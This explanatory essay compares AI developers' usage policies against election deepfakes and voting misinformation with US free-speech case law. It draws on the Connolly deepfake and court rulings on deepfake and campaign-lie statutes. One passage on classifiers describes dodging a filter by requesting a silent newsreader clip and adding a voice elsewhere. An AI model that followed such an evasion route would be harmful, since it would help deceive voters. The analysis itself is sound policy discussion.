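# AI Developers' Rules on Deceptive Political Content, Compared with Free-Speech Law

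## Who sets the rules and whom free-speech law binds

Companies that develop AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish usage policies, which are contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the models. These policies restrict a good deal of political content, including fake recordings of candidates and false information about voting. Several American states have passed laws to ban some of the same material, but courts have blocked a number of them under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government, but not private companies, from abridging the freedom of speech.

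The difference matters most in the last days of a campaign. On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland voted for a president, an account named RTÉ News AI put a video on Facebook that looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. A copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. A copy of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent said that the election was off and that her rival Heather Humphreys would automatically become president. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* noted that unnatural mouth movements gave the video away. The video was a deepfake, which is realistic synthetic media (images, audio or video that software has generated or substantially altered) showing a real person saying or doing something they did not.

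The video drew almost 30,000 views in about twelve hours before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it, The Irish Times reported in *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The Irish Times attributed the removal to an enquiry from another newspaper, while the Irish Examiner attributed it to concerns that Ireland's Electoral Commission had raised. Connolly also complained to the Commission, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. A month later, the Commission's head, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that tackling such videos is like "whack-a-mole", RTÉ reported in *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*.

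American candidates had the same trouble a year later. In late October 2026, X took down two videos about Democratic Senate candidates. One was a mock newscast attacking Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and the other showed a supposed former student of James Talarico in Texas confessing to camera. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thought a Russian network known as Storm-1516 had probably made them. X suspended the users who first posted the videos, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News.

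If the Connolly video had shown one of these American candidates, a legislature, a court, a platform and a model developer would each have had some power over it.

### What a legislature and a court can do

A legislature has to act in advance, by passing a law that such a video would break. California did so in September 2024 with AB 2839, which covered "materially deceptive" election media, meaning audio or video altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The law allowed anyone who received such media to sue. It would clearly have covered the Connolly video, along with many political jokes that carried no disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who posts parody under the name Mr. Reagan, sued on the day the governor signed the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Kohls and two other plaintiffs were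 entitled to a permanent order against enforcement.

A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. AB 2839 was content-based because it covered fakes of candidates and voting machines but not fakes of film stars. Viewpoint discrimination, the most suspect kind of content-based rule, means treating speech differently according to the side it takes. AB 2839 did this by prohibiting a fake that made a candidate look corrupt but not one that made the same candidate look heroic. A 2025 Montana law had a similar slant, requiring disclaimers on negative political ads containing AI-generated material, as MediaPost reported in *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

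Laws of this kind must survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The government must prove that it is pursuing a compelling interest and using the least restrictive means. Most states meet the first requirement. The California court accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, citing robocalls, supposedly from Joe Biden, that urged people not to vote before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But the state failed the second requirement because it could already use defamation, privacy and copyright law, and had not shown that fact-checking or public education would fail. Hawaii lost on the same requirement in January 2026. Its law covered deceptive media that merely risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and the judge held that the state had not tailored it narrowly enough, in a ruling excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

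Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding than strict scrutiny, and courts generally apply it to laws that restrict speech regardless of its message. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may not burden much more speech than that interest requires. A town's limit on how loud campaign trucks may be after ten at night would probably pass if it applied equally to all parties.

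How far a ruling against a law reaches depends on the kind of challenge. A successful facial challenge invalidates the law as written, for everybody, while a successful as-applied challenge only stops its use against a particular speaker. Kohls brought both, according to an earlier order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Had Kohls won only the as-applied claim, California could still have enforced AB 2839 against someone else who posted a video like the one of Connolly.

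In election cases, a preliminary injunction often settles the matter in practice, because the vote comes before the trial. Such an order can suspend enforcement of a law until the judge decides the whole case. To get one, a plaintiff must show, among other things, a good chance of winning and a harm that a later judgment could not repair. Kohls had one within fifteen days of suing. In Montana, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the political action committee whose advertising Bartel coordinates had mailed out AI-generated images of state politicians. Some showed candidates holding pride flags, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to their lawyers' page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The law applied in the 60 days before an election, as KTVQ reported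 in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). They got their injunction in mid-September, whereas an order in December would have come too late to help them. It covers only the ads of Bartel and the committee, as Lutey (2026) described it in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes during a lawsuit because the legislator challenging it, Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, Bloomberg Law reported in *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The same video may therefore be illegal in one state and not covered by a specific deepfake law in another.

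Even a valid law would have done little for voters who saw the Irish bulletin, because the bulletin had its effect within half a day and fifteen days is fast for a court. A lawsuit also needs a defendant. When the maker is a known opponent, a candidate can at least send a lawyer's letter, as the Democrat Rebecca Cooke did to the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden in a case that Walker (2026) covered in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*. Sending one to Storm-1516 would be useless. A narrower statute might still deter a domestic faker. The California court suggested one limited to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the date or manner of voting, and the fake correspondent's claim that the election was cancelled would come close to fitting it.

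### Why the platform is free to act

X removed the Brown and Talarico videos without needing a court order, and the people who posted them could not have won a First Amendment case against it, because the amendment restrains governments. Lawyers call this the state-action principle. The Supreme Court applied it in 2019 to MNN, a private corporation that ran New York's public-access television channels. Two producers whom MNN had banned sued, saying it was punishing them for the views in their film, and lost. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body that opens its property to other people's speech "is not transformed by that fact alone into a state actor" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter).

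Free-speech law can also bind a private body that becomes a state actor. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists three ways this can happen: the state compels the action in question, entwines itself with the body in carrying out its functions, or delegates a public function to it. Compulsion is the most relevant to AI companies. If the White House forced a developer to block jokes about the president, a user whose joke the model refused could argue that the refusal was the government's action. A developer that adopted the same rule voluntarily would not violate anyone's constitutional rights.

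That leaves open whether a legislature could order companies to carry political speech they dislike. Florida and Texas tried this in 2021, with laws that limited how large social-media companies could remove, demote or label users' posts. Texas's law barred them from doing so based on a post's viewpoint. One appeals court treated moderation as editorial judgement and kept Florida's law on hold; another held that moderation was "not speech" and let Texas go ahead. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside both rulings. The companies had brought facial challenges, which required the lower courts to work out everything the laws covered and ask whether a substantial number of those applications were unconstitutional, compared with the legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had done this. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) treats this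 point about facial challenges as the holding.

The majority also explained why Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to the platforms' main feeds. Justice Elena Kagan started from older cases, which held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. She wrote that choosing and arranging other people's words is "expressive activity of its own", a phrase quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group. This was true even though Facebook and YouTube accept nearly everything. Texas's stated aim of correcting the mix of viewpoints on the platforms was not a valid interest, so the law failed even intermediate scrutiny. No justice dissented from the result, but the separate opinions of Justices Thomas and Alito sometimes read more like dissents, as AEI observed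 in *The Supreme Court’s Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024).

If Texas ordered X to restore the Talarico video on the ground that deleting it showed bias, X would therefore have a strong defence. A model developer's position is less certain. *Moody* concerned public feeds that a company compiles, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to one person and looks more like direct messaging, on which the Court declined to rule. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. By that reasoning, a written ban on fake candidates, drafted by people at the company, is easier to defend than a refusal the model generates without such a rule. Another argument favours the developer more than the platform. A user who asks for a fake bulletin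 wants the company's product to create it, and a law forcing the company to create the bulletin would be at least as hard to defend as one forcing it to carry the bulletin.

The uncertainty concerns only what would happen if a state passed a law requiring developers to serve political users. Without such a law, a user has no First Amendment right to a model's help, whether or not the refusal counts as speech.

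### What a usage policy is and where it acts

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a typical example. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use its model, Claude, through another company's app, whether they are in Dublin or Dallas. Among other things, it bars content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including undisclosed synthetic media. A developer can put a rule like this into effect at four points.

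Customers accept the developer's terms as a contract by using the product. This takes the developer almost no effort and gives it grounds to act later. But the terms alone stop only people who read and follow them, and the maker of the Connolly video presumably did not.

Before release, a developer can train the model itself to decline certain requests. Anthropic does not describe this training in its policy, so users can read the rule but not how the model learned to apply it, and the model may not apply the rule as written.

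Many developers run classifiers, models that flag suspect requests or outputs, alongside the main model. Anthropic warns users that its real-time safeguards may block an output and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", acknowledging that filters also stop people who have broken no rule. Filters can also be evaded. Someone who asks for a clip of a newsreader announcing a candidate's withdrawal may trip a filter, but the same person could ask for a silent clip of a woman at a news desk and add the voice elsewhere.

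**Account bans.** Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or end it. Banned users may not return through another account. Bans work best against repeated misuse, since a pattern is easier to spot than a single request. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write under their names. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the operation had by then targeted news outlets around the world with almost 100 fabricated stories, and some outlets had published them.

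A ban usually comes after the speech. Training and filters act before it, so only they could have let a developer prevent the Connolly video from being made. Their mistakes are also the hardest to see, because refusing a satirist leaves nothing for others to see and object to. If a model is open-weight, people can download its files and run it on their own machines, where the developer's filters and bans no longer apply, though the training remains until someone undoes it.

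All four points support rules that no American state could enact. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", about parties and policies as well as candidates, whereas the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment can protect even a knowing lie. A company does not have to follow the constitutional standard, though whether it should choose rules closer to that standard is a separate question. A developer may lawfully refuse far more than a state may punish. It still has to work out which of those refusals it can carry out with tolerable accuracy, and which would block satire and ordinary campaigning along with the fakes.

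## When the law can punish a political lie

American governments, unlike Anthropic, usually can't act against a political statement just because it is false. They can punish a lie that ruins someone's reputation or cheats someone out of money, and probably a lie about how to vote, but most campaign lies are legal.

### Why falsity is not enough

The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water board in California, falsely claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made such a claim a federal crime, whatever the liar hoped to gain by it. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act violated the First Amendment, though no single opinion had five votes.

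Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices. The government wanted the Court to treat false statements like the few kinds of speech, such as defamation, fraud and incitement, that have historically fallen outside the First Amendment. It quoted earlier opinions that had called falsehoods worthless. Kennedy answered that those remarks all came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other recognised harm, never from a case about a law that punished falsity by itself. He also saw no natural limit to the government's argument. If Congress could make it a crime to lie about medals, it could list other subjects on which lying was a crime.

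Kennedy therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the Act failed. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public think less of real medals. Alvarez was widely ridiculed online and in the press, and the government could not show that such ridicule was too weak a remedy. It could also have exposed impostors without sending anyone to prison by creating a searchable database of medal winners.

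Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, supplied the other two votes. Breyer applied intermediate scrutiny because false statements of fact contribute less to public debate than true ones. He asked whether the Act harmed speech out of proportion to its benefits, and thought it did. It covered lies told to anyone, anywhere, and fear of prosecution can silence people who are telling the truth. A government with a general power to prosecute lies might also use it selectively against unpopular people. Breyer said Congress could repair the law by requiring proof of a specific harm or by limiting the crime to settings where such lies were likely to do harm. Congress took much the same course a year later. The new Act punishes fraudulent claims about military service only if the liar intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's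 *United States v. Alvarez*.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have upheld the original Stolen Valor Act. In his *Alvarez* dissent, he called the lies it covered verifiably false and without value, and noted that Alvarez's lawyer could not name any truthful speech the Act might deter. That is a good argument about medals, because there are records of who received them. It is much weaker for campaign claims, where speakers often disagree about whether a statement is false.

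Because no opinion in *Alvarez* won a majority, lower courts were unsure which test to apply. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), they may treat the narrowest reasoning on the winning side as the Court's holding. Prosecutors defending a Minnesota law against campaign lies argued that Breyer's opinion was the narrowest, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The trial judge agreed with them about the test, but the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, did not. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), it held that *Alvarez* was not about political speech and that laws regulating political speech were still subject to strict scrutiny.

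The prosecutors may not have gained much from Breyer's test. He had written that a political lie is more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution could itself change the result of an election. Minnesota's side asked the Supreme Court to decide how far the First Amendment protects falsehoods designed to deceive voters, but the Court declined in March 2015 (SCOTUSblog, *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee*).

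### The lies that remain punishable

All six justices in the *Alvarez* majority accepted that many older laws against lying were valid. Each of those laws requires something besides a false statement.

| Kind of lie | What else the law requires | An example from a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Damage to a real person's reputation, and fault on the speaker's part | A mailer invents a bribery conviction for an opponent |
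| Fraud | A material lie, told knowingly to make someone act on it; the victim relies on it and suffers a loss | A fundraiser collects money for a candidate and keeps it |
| Perjury | An oath | A candidate lies in sworn testimony about where she lives |
| Lying to federal officials | A statement to the government on an official matter | A campaign treasurer gives investigators invented figures |
| Impersonating an official | A pretence of being a government officer or speaking for the government, usually with some act in that role | A caller poses as an election officer and demands a voter's details |

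Of the categories of speech the law can punish, fraud is the one states have tried hardest to stretch. In *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas* (2015), Massachusetts's highest court rejected state officials' argument that a law against campaign lies was justified because a lie that swings an election defrauds the voters. The law did not require prosecutors to show that anyone had relied on the lie or lost anything by it. That would have been hard to prove, because ballots are secret and nobody can identify the voters whom a lie persuaded.

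### Actual malice

Defamation law is the best fit for a false attack on a candidate, but the Supreme Court made defamation difficult to prove in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over a newspaper advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and contained errors about the conduct of the local police. A jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award and held that a public official must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The same rule applies to attacks on candidates, in criminal libel cases as well as civil suits.

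Suppose a mailer falsely accuses a candidate for mayor of taking $20,000 from the builder who won the town's road contract. If the writer invented the payment, he knew the claim was false, and she can prove actual malice. She would lose if he copied the claim from a newspaper that had got the story wrong. She would also lose if he misread a list of donors and confused her with someone of the same name, because carelessness is not actual malice. A private citizen in her position could often win by proving carelessness alone.

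Recklessness lies between those cases. Suppose the author had only an anonymous email, told a colleague it was probably rubbish, and printed the accusation anyway. Courts ask whether a speaker published a claim despite having serious doubts about it. This author did, and his remark to his colleague is the evidence. Without that remark, the candidate would need other clear and convincing evidence of his state of mind.

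The word "malice" is misleading here, because hatred of the candidate is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove it. An author who hates her and wants to destroy her career is still protected if the payment turns out to be real.

### Five laws against campaign lies

Several states used the mental element from *Sullivan* in laws against false statements about candidates, including statements that harmed nobody's reputation. Between 2007 and 2023, courts ruled against five such laws.

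Washington's law prohibited anyone from sponsoring, with actual malice, advertising that contained "a false statement of material fact about a candidate for public office". In 2002 Marilou Rickert, a Green Party candidate for the state senate, mailed a brochure alleging that her opponent, Tim Sheldon, had voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged. According to The Spokesman-Review, Sheldon had in fact voted against the state budget, largely because it authorised the closure. The state's Public Disclosure Commission fined Rickert $1,000, months after Sheldon had won with about 79 per cent of the vote.

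In *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court struck the law down. *Sullivan* removes protection from statements that are both defamatory and made with actual malice, but Washington's law required malice and not defamation. The law also let candidates lie about themselves, which undermined the claim that it protected elections. Four justices denied that the state could judge truth in political debate at all. Chief Justice Gerry Alexander, the fifth vote, thought this went too far because a state may still penalise defamatory political speech. *House Bill 1286* (2009), introduced in the state legislature at the Public Disclosure Commission's request, cited his concurring opinion and dealt with "false and defamatory" statements.

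The Minnesota law that the Eighth Circuit considered covered paid advertising and campaign material that the speaker knew was false or circulated with reckless disregard for whether it was. It applied to claims about both candidates and ballot questions (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2015). Two groups that campaigned against extra school funding challenged the ballot-question part. The court found that part unnecessary, too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. A newspaper could print a false claim in an editorial without risk, while a local group could face charges for making the same claim in a paid advertisement on the same page.

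The state relied mainly on common sense to show that lies change elections, and the judges considered that too little to justify restricting political speech. They also considered a case in which supporters of a school bond had complained under the law about seventeen statements by its opponents, including a claim that an architecture firm had tried to bribe the speaker with World Series tickets. An administrative judge dismissed fourteen of the complaints at the outset, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long hearing process.

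Massachusetts law allowed up to six months in prison for a false statement about a candidate that was "designed or tends to aid or to injure or defeat such candidate". Two weeks before the 2014 election, State Representative Brian Mannal sought a criminal complaint against Melissa Lucas, whose political action committee had published brochures accusing him of helping convicted sex offenders at public expense. He told the press that the brochures could put Lucas in prison. The committee held back a radio advertisement, Mannal won by 205 votes, and the first hearing took place six weeks after the election.

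The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that the law would criminalize a candidate's false claim in a debate to have received the Medal of Honor, the same lie that *Alvarez* had protected, and would also cover two friends arguing in a pub. The court based its decision on the free-speech clause of the state constitution, so Massachusetts would still be bound by strict scrutiny even if the US Supreme Court adopted Breyer's more lenient test for laws against political lies.

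Ohio banned knowingly or recklessly false statements about a candidate that were "designed to promote the election, nomination, or defeat of the candidate". Steven Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, filed a complaint under the law in 2010 after Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" by supporting the Affordable Care Act. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found five faults in the law. It did not guarantee a ruling before the election. It let frivolous complaints through to a hearing. It treated a lie about a candidate's shoe size like a lie about his vote on a major bill. It applied to the billboard company as well as the group that wrote the message. And it could damage a campaign that had not broken the law while failing to help the victim of a real lie in time.

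Driehaus had also sued the group for defamation, and the same court rejected that claim (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case*).

A 1931 North Carolina law made it a crime to circulate "derogatory reports" about a candidate, knowing them to be false or "in reckless disregard" of whether they were. In 2020 Attorney General Josh Stein, running for re-election, broadcast an advertisement accusing his opponent of leaving 1,500 rape kits untested. Almost two years later, a prosecutor was preparing to take the case to a grand jury. In *Juliette Grimmett v. Nancy Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law was probably unconstitutional. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, but the judges found it hard to imagine the challengers losing.

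The judges gave two reasons. First, as the law was worded, someone who passed on a damaging rumour without caring whether it was true would commit a crime even if it was true. The second reason would have applied even if that wording had been fixed. North Carolina made it a crime to lie about candidates for office, but not about celebrities, business people or private citizens. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state may ban libel but may not ban only the libel that criticises the government, and the judges thought a ban on libelling only candidates came too close to that.

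This second reason casts doubt on Washington's fix. Alexander would have allowed a state to penalise defamatory statements about candidates. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, a law limited to defamation of candidates would still single out one subject, and the state would have to explain why ordinary defamation law, which covers everyone, was not enough.

### Who decides what is true

Some judges objected that officeholders and political rivals could abuse these laws. In Washington the governor appointed the members of the commission that would rule on attacks by the governor's own opponents. In Ohio anyone could file a complaint, including a rival who wanted to tie up a campaign in its last weeks. Ohio's attorney general made this point to the US Supreme Court in an unusual brief, which the Eighth Circuit quoted at length. Everyone accused had to respond, but fewer than one complaint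 in five succeeded. Between 2001 and 2010 Ohio's elections commission found violations in 90 cases. It dismissed 260 for lack of probable cause and another 48 after a hearing, and 112 more ended because the person complaining withdrew or lost interest, typically once the election was over.

Courts also questioned the government's competence to judge political claims. The Massachusetts court observed that checking a claim about a candidate's voting record may require close study of legislative history, which is hard to finish before polling day. The Eighth Circuit added that many alleged lies about a ballot question are guesses about what will happen if it passes. It concluded that citizens, not the government, should monitor falsehood in politics.

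The best argument for these laws is that a lie told just before an election leaves no time for a reply. The Massachusetts court accepted this point but noted that the state's law applied from the day a candidate announced. The Eighth Circuit answered that a complaint procedure is no faster than a rebuttal, and that a false complaint can spread the damage.

When an AI developer bans false political statements, the objections about power apply less than the objections about competence. The developer cannot fine or jail anyone, and a rival campaign cannot force a user through a hearing. But to decide whether Sheldon voted to close the camp, a model would need the budget bill, the record of the vote and an understanding of why he cast it, and it would have seconds rather than months to decide.

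### Lies about when and how to vote

Lies about voting procedure differ from other political lies because officials have to settle the facts anyway. An election has one correct date and a published list of ways to vote, so a court can punish someone for giving the wrong date without taking a side in a political argument. The harm is also more direct, because a voter who believes the lie may not get to vote at all.

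The Supreme Court has endorsed such laws only in passing, in a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). The Court struck down Minnesota's ban on voters wearing political badges and shirts in polling places because nobody could tell reliably what counted as political. In the footnote, the majority added that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That statement was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts as a holding would, but it is strong evidence of how the justices would rule on a narrow law.

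Federal prosecutors brought such a case against Douglass Mackey, who posted pro-Trump material on Twitter as Ricky Vaughn and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. A week before the presidential election, he posted images urging Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message, which was impossible. Newsday described one that showed a woman in front of an "African Americans for Hillary" sign, with text telling people to avoid the queue and text "Hillary" to a five-digit number. About 5,000 people texted the number. Roughly 98 per cent of them received an automatic reply saying the advertisement did not come from the Clinton campaign, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

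Prosecutors charged Mackey under Section 241, not under a law against lying about elections. Section 241 is a civil-rights statute more than 150 years old that punishes two or more people who conspire to injure others in exercising their rights. The jury at first told the judge that it could not agree, but it convicted Mackey in March 2023, and he received seven months in prison. Free-speech advocates objected, and the *Harvard Law Review* called the precedent dangerous, according to The Washington Times (2025).

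In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal because the government had not proved an agreement. Members of a private chat group called the War Room had discussed similar images a few days earlier. But Mackey had posted nothing there for two weeks, and the group received more than 600 messages a day, only twelve of which concerned the scheme. He testified that he had found the images on a public message board, and the government did not dispute that he had downloaded them there. Another member, known as Microchip, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, but he had never met or spoken to Mackey.

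The judges assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 covers deceiving voters, because Mackey won either way. They also did not rule on the First Amendment, so the voting-procedure exception is as strong as it was before. But the ruling exposes a gap in federal law. Both sides accepted that posting the images on his own would not have been a crime under Section 241, even if Mackey had meant to cheat people of their votes. Someone who works alone therefore needs to worry about Section 241 much less than a group does, though a state statute aimed at the lie itself could still apply.

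### One false sentence under every test

The fake Irish bulletin claimed that the leading candidate had withdrawn from the race. Suppose someone posts the same claim about a US Senate candidate three days before the vote, as a plain written message, knowing it is false and hoping her supporters will stay home.

A state that punished the message merely for being false would lose under Kennedy's test. It would have a fair chance under Breyer's test if its law covered only deliberate lies told shortly before an election and likely to make people lose their votes. A court that followed the Eighth Circuit would not apply Breyer's test, because the message is political.

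The candidate could easily prove actual malice, since the author knew the truth. But defamation also requires damage to her reputation, and the message probably does none, because withdrawing from a race is not disgraceful. If the author had added that she was withdrawing because of a bribery charge, she would have a good case. A fraud claim would fail because the ballot is secret and there is no measurable loss. Laws against impersonating officials would not apply, since nobody has impersonated one.

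The Ohio and Massachusetts laws would have covered the message, and Washington's and Minnesota's would have covered it if it had appeared in a campaign advertisement. North Carolina's might not have, because a report that someone has withdrawn is hardly derogatory. Given how the courts have ruled, none of these laws would help the candidate now.

That leaves the exception for voting procedure. A prosecutor could argue that the message misleads people about whom they can vote for, which is close to misleading them about how to vote. A defence lawyer would reply that it is a false statement about a candidate, like the ones in Ohio, and that it misstates nothing about the date, place or method of voting. The *Mansky* footnote does not settle the point. The fake correspondent in the Irish video then announced that the election was off, a statement that would be much easier to punish under a narrow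 state law.

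## Parody and satire: what a reasonable viewer would believe

A false statement is defamatory only if its audience could take it for a fact. Parody and satire often contain literally false statements, which American courts protect when no reasonable reader would believe them. Judges developed this test for cartoons, mock advertisements and spoof articles, which usually contain something that shows they are jokes, but a realistic video of a candidate may not.

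### From Falwell to Milkovich

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for Campari, a liqueur. In the real advertisements, celebrities described their "first time" tasting the drink. In *Hustler*'s version, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

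In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court overturned Falwell's award for emotional distress without dissent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress a caricature causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that this caricature was too outrageous to count as political cartooning. Rehnquist agreed that it was inferior to the great political cartoons, but he thought jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes, or by whether they disliked the message. The magazine's intent to hurt Falwell did not matter either, since cartoonists often want to hurt their subjects.

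*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) limited this protection. An Ohio sports columnist had written that a school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, lied under oath about a brawl at a match. Ohio's courts treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under the heading "TD Says", after the columnist's initials. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution gives no blanket protection to opinion and that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". The column plainly accused Milkovich of perjury, and a court could check the accusation against his testimony. By contrast, the statement that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin cannot be proved false.

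*Milkovich* was about the word "opinion", but the same reasoning probably applies to the word "satire". If a realistic video shows a candidate taking a bribe, and viewers would still believe the accusation after reading a caption that calls it satire, the caption should not protect the video's maker from liability.

### Whose belief counts

A lawsuit against *Esquire* illustrates the test. In May 2011 WND Books, run by Joseph Farah, published a book by Jerome Corsi arguing that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The next day *Esquire*'s politics blog published a spoof news story saying that Farah had decided to recall and pulp all 200,000 copies. According to Farah and Corsi, customers demanded refunds and bookshops took the book off their shelves. About ninety minutes after publishing the story, *Esquire* added a note that it had "committed satire". The two men sued for more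 than $120 million and lost without a trial in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (D.C. Cir. 2013).

The judges' reasoning can be laid out in steps:

1. Take the work as a whole, as the readers to whom it was addressed would have understood it.
2. Consider its setting, including the type of publication, the genre, the publication's history of similar pieces and the public argument the piece joined.
3. Ask whether a reasonable reader, after time for reflection, could take the work as stating actual facts about a real person. If not, the claim fails.
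4. If so, ask whether those facts can be proved false and whether they would harm the person's reputation. Only then does the speaker's state of mind matter.

*Esquire* won at the third step. Readers of its politics blog knew about the dispute over Obama's birth certificate and had seen earlier spoofs such as "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld". They would not have believed that Farah, after promoting the book for weeks, had dropped it the day after publication because of a document released three weeks earlier. The story also credited Corsi with an invented book about a moon-landing cover-up and quoted an anonymous insider swearing at length. The judges thought that these clues together left no doubt that the story was satire, though any one of them might not have been enough.

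Farah and Corsi's best evidence was that real people had believed the story. The court replied that the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable reader, and that satire always fools some people. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet mocking religious persecution at first pleased the churchmen it ridiculed. Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic reprinted Benjamin Franklin's fictitious speech by an unwed mother as news.

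This reasonable reader, though, follows politics, recognises *Esquire*'s habits and takes time to think. The bookseller who heard about the recall second-hand had none of these advantages. The court protected *Esquire* anyway, because otherwise a satirist's liability would depend on his least attentive readers. That is a defensible choice about who should bear the harm of a misunderstanding, but it is little help in estimating how many people a given spoof will fool.

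### When the parodist hides the joke

Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, made a Facebook page that copied the name and profile picture of his local police department's page. In less than a day he posted about half a dozen announcements, including ones for free abortions in a police van and a "Pedophile Reform event". He deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. When the police posted a warning about the fake page, he copied the warning onto it. Officers arrested him under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police operations. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

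Novak then sued the officers and the city. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the region let part of the suit continue. Judge Amul Thapar wrote that the legal test is based on a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook", and that a parody need not announce itself. He noted that *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, does not have to explain that John Bolton has not urged war against the sun. But the court held that whether Novak's page was a parody was a question of fact for a jury. The D.C. Circuit had treated the same question as one of law, which let it end Farah's case early. Waiting for a jury can keep satirists in court for years, even if they eventually win.

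The Sixth Circuit ended Novak's suit in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022) by ruling that the officers had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. The First Amendment protects mocking the police but not impersonating them. The judges thought it was hard to say which of the two Novak was doing when he deleted the comments and copied the warning, and no earlier case had answered that question. They also doubted that the page had been worth a prosecution. The ruling leaves open whether the page was a lawful parody.

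Novak asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and *The Onion* supported him with a brief that was partly a parody itself. *The Onion* argued that a parody works by imitating the real thing closely enough that readers believe it for a moment, then realise their mistake and laugh, and that a label at the top spoils the joke by removing that moment of belief. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Ashley Belanger reported that a federal judge accepted a similar argument against California's labelling rule for election deepfakes, finding that the label "drowns out" a parody's message.

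The argument is strongest for readers who keep reading long enough to reach the second stage. The Parma police received eleven calls about Novak's page. Some callers wanted to report a fake, and others wondered whether the real page had been hacked. We can't calculate an error rate from those calls because nobody knows how many people saw the page, or how many were fooled and never called.

### Parody that borrows a brand

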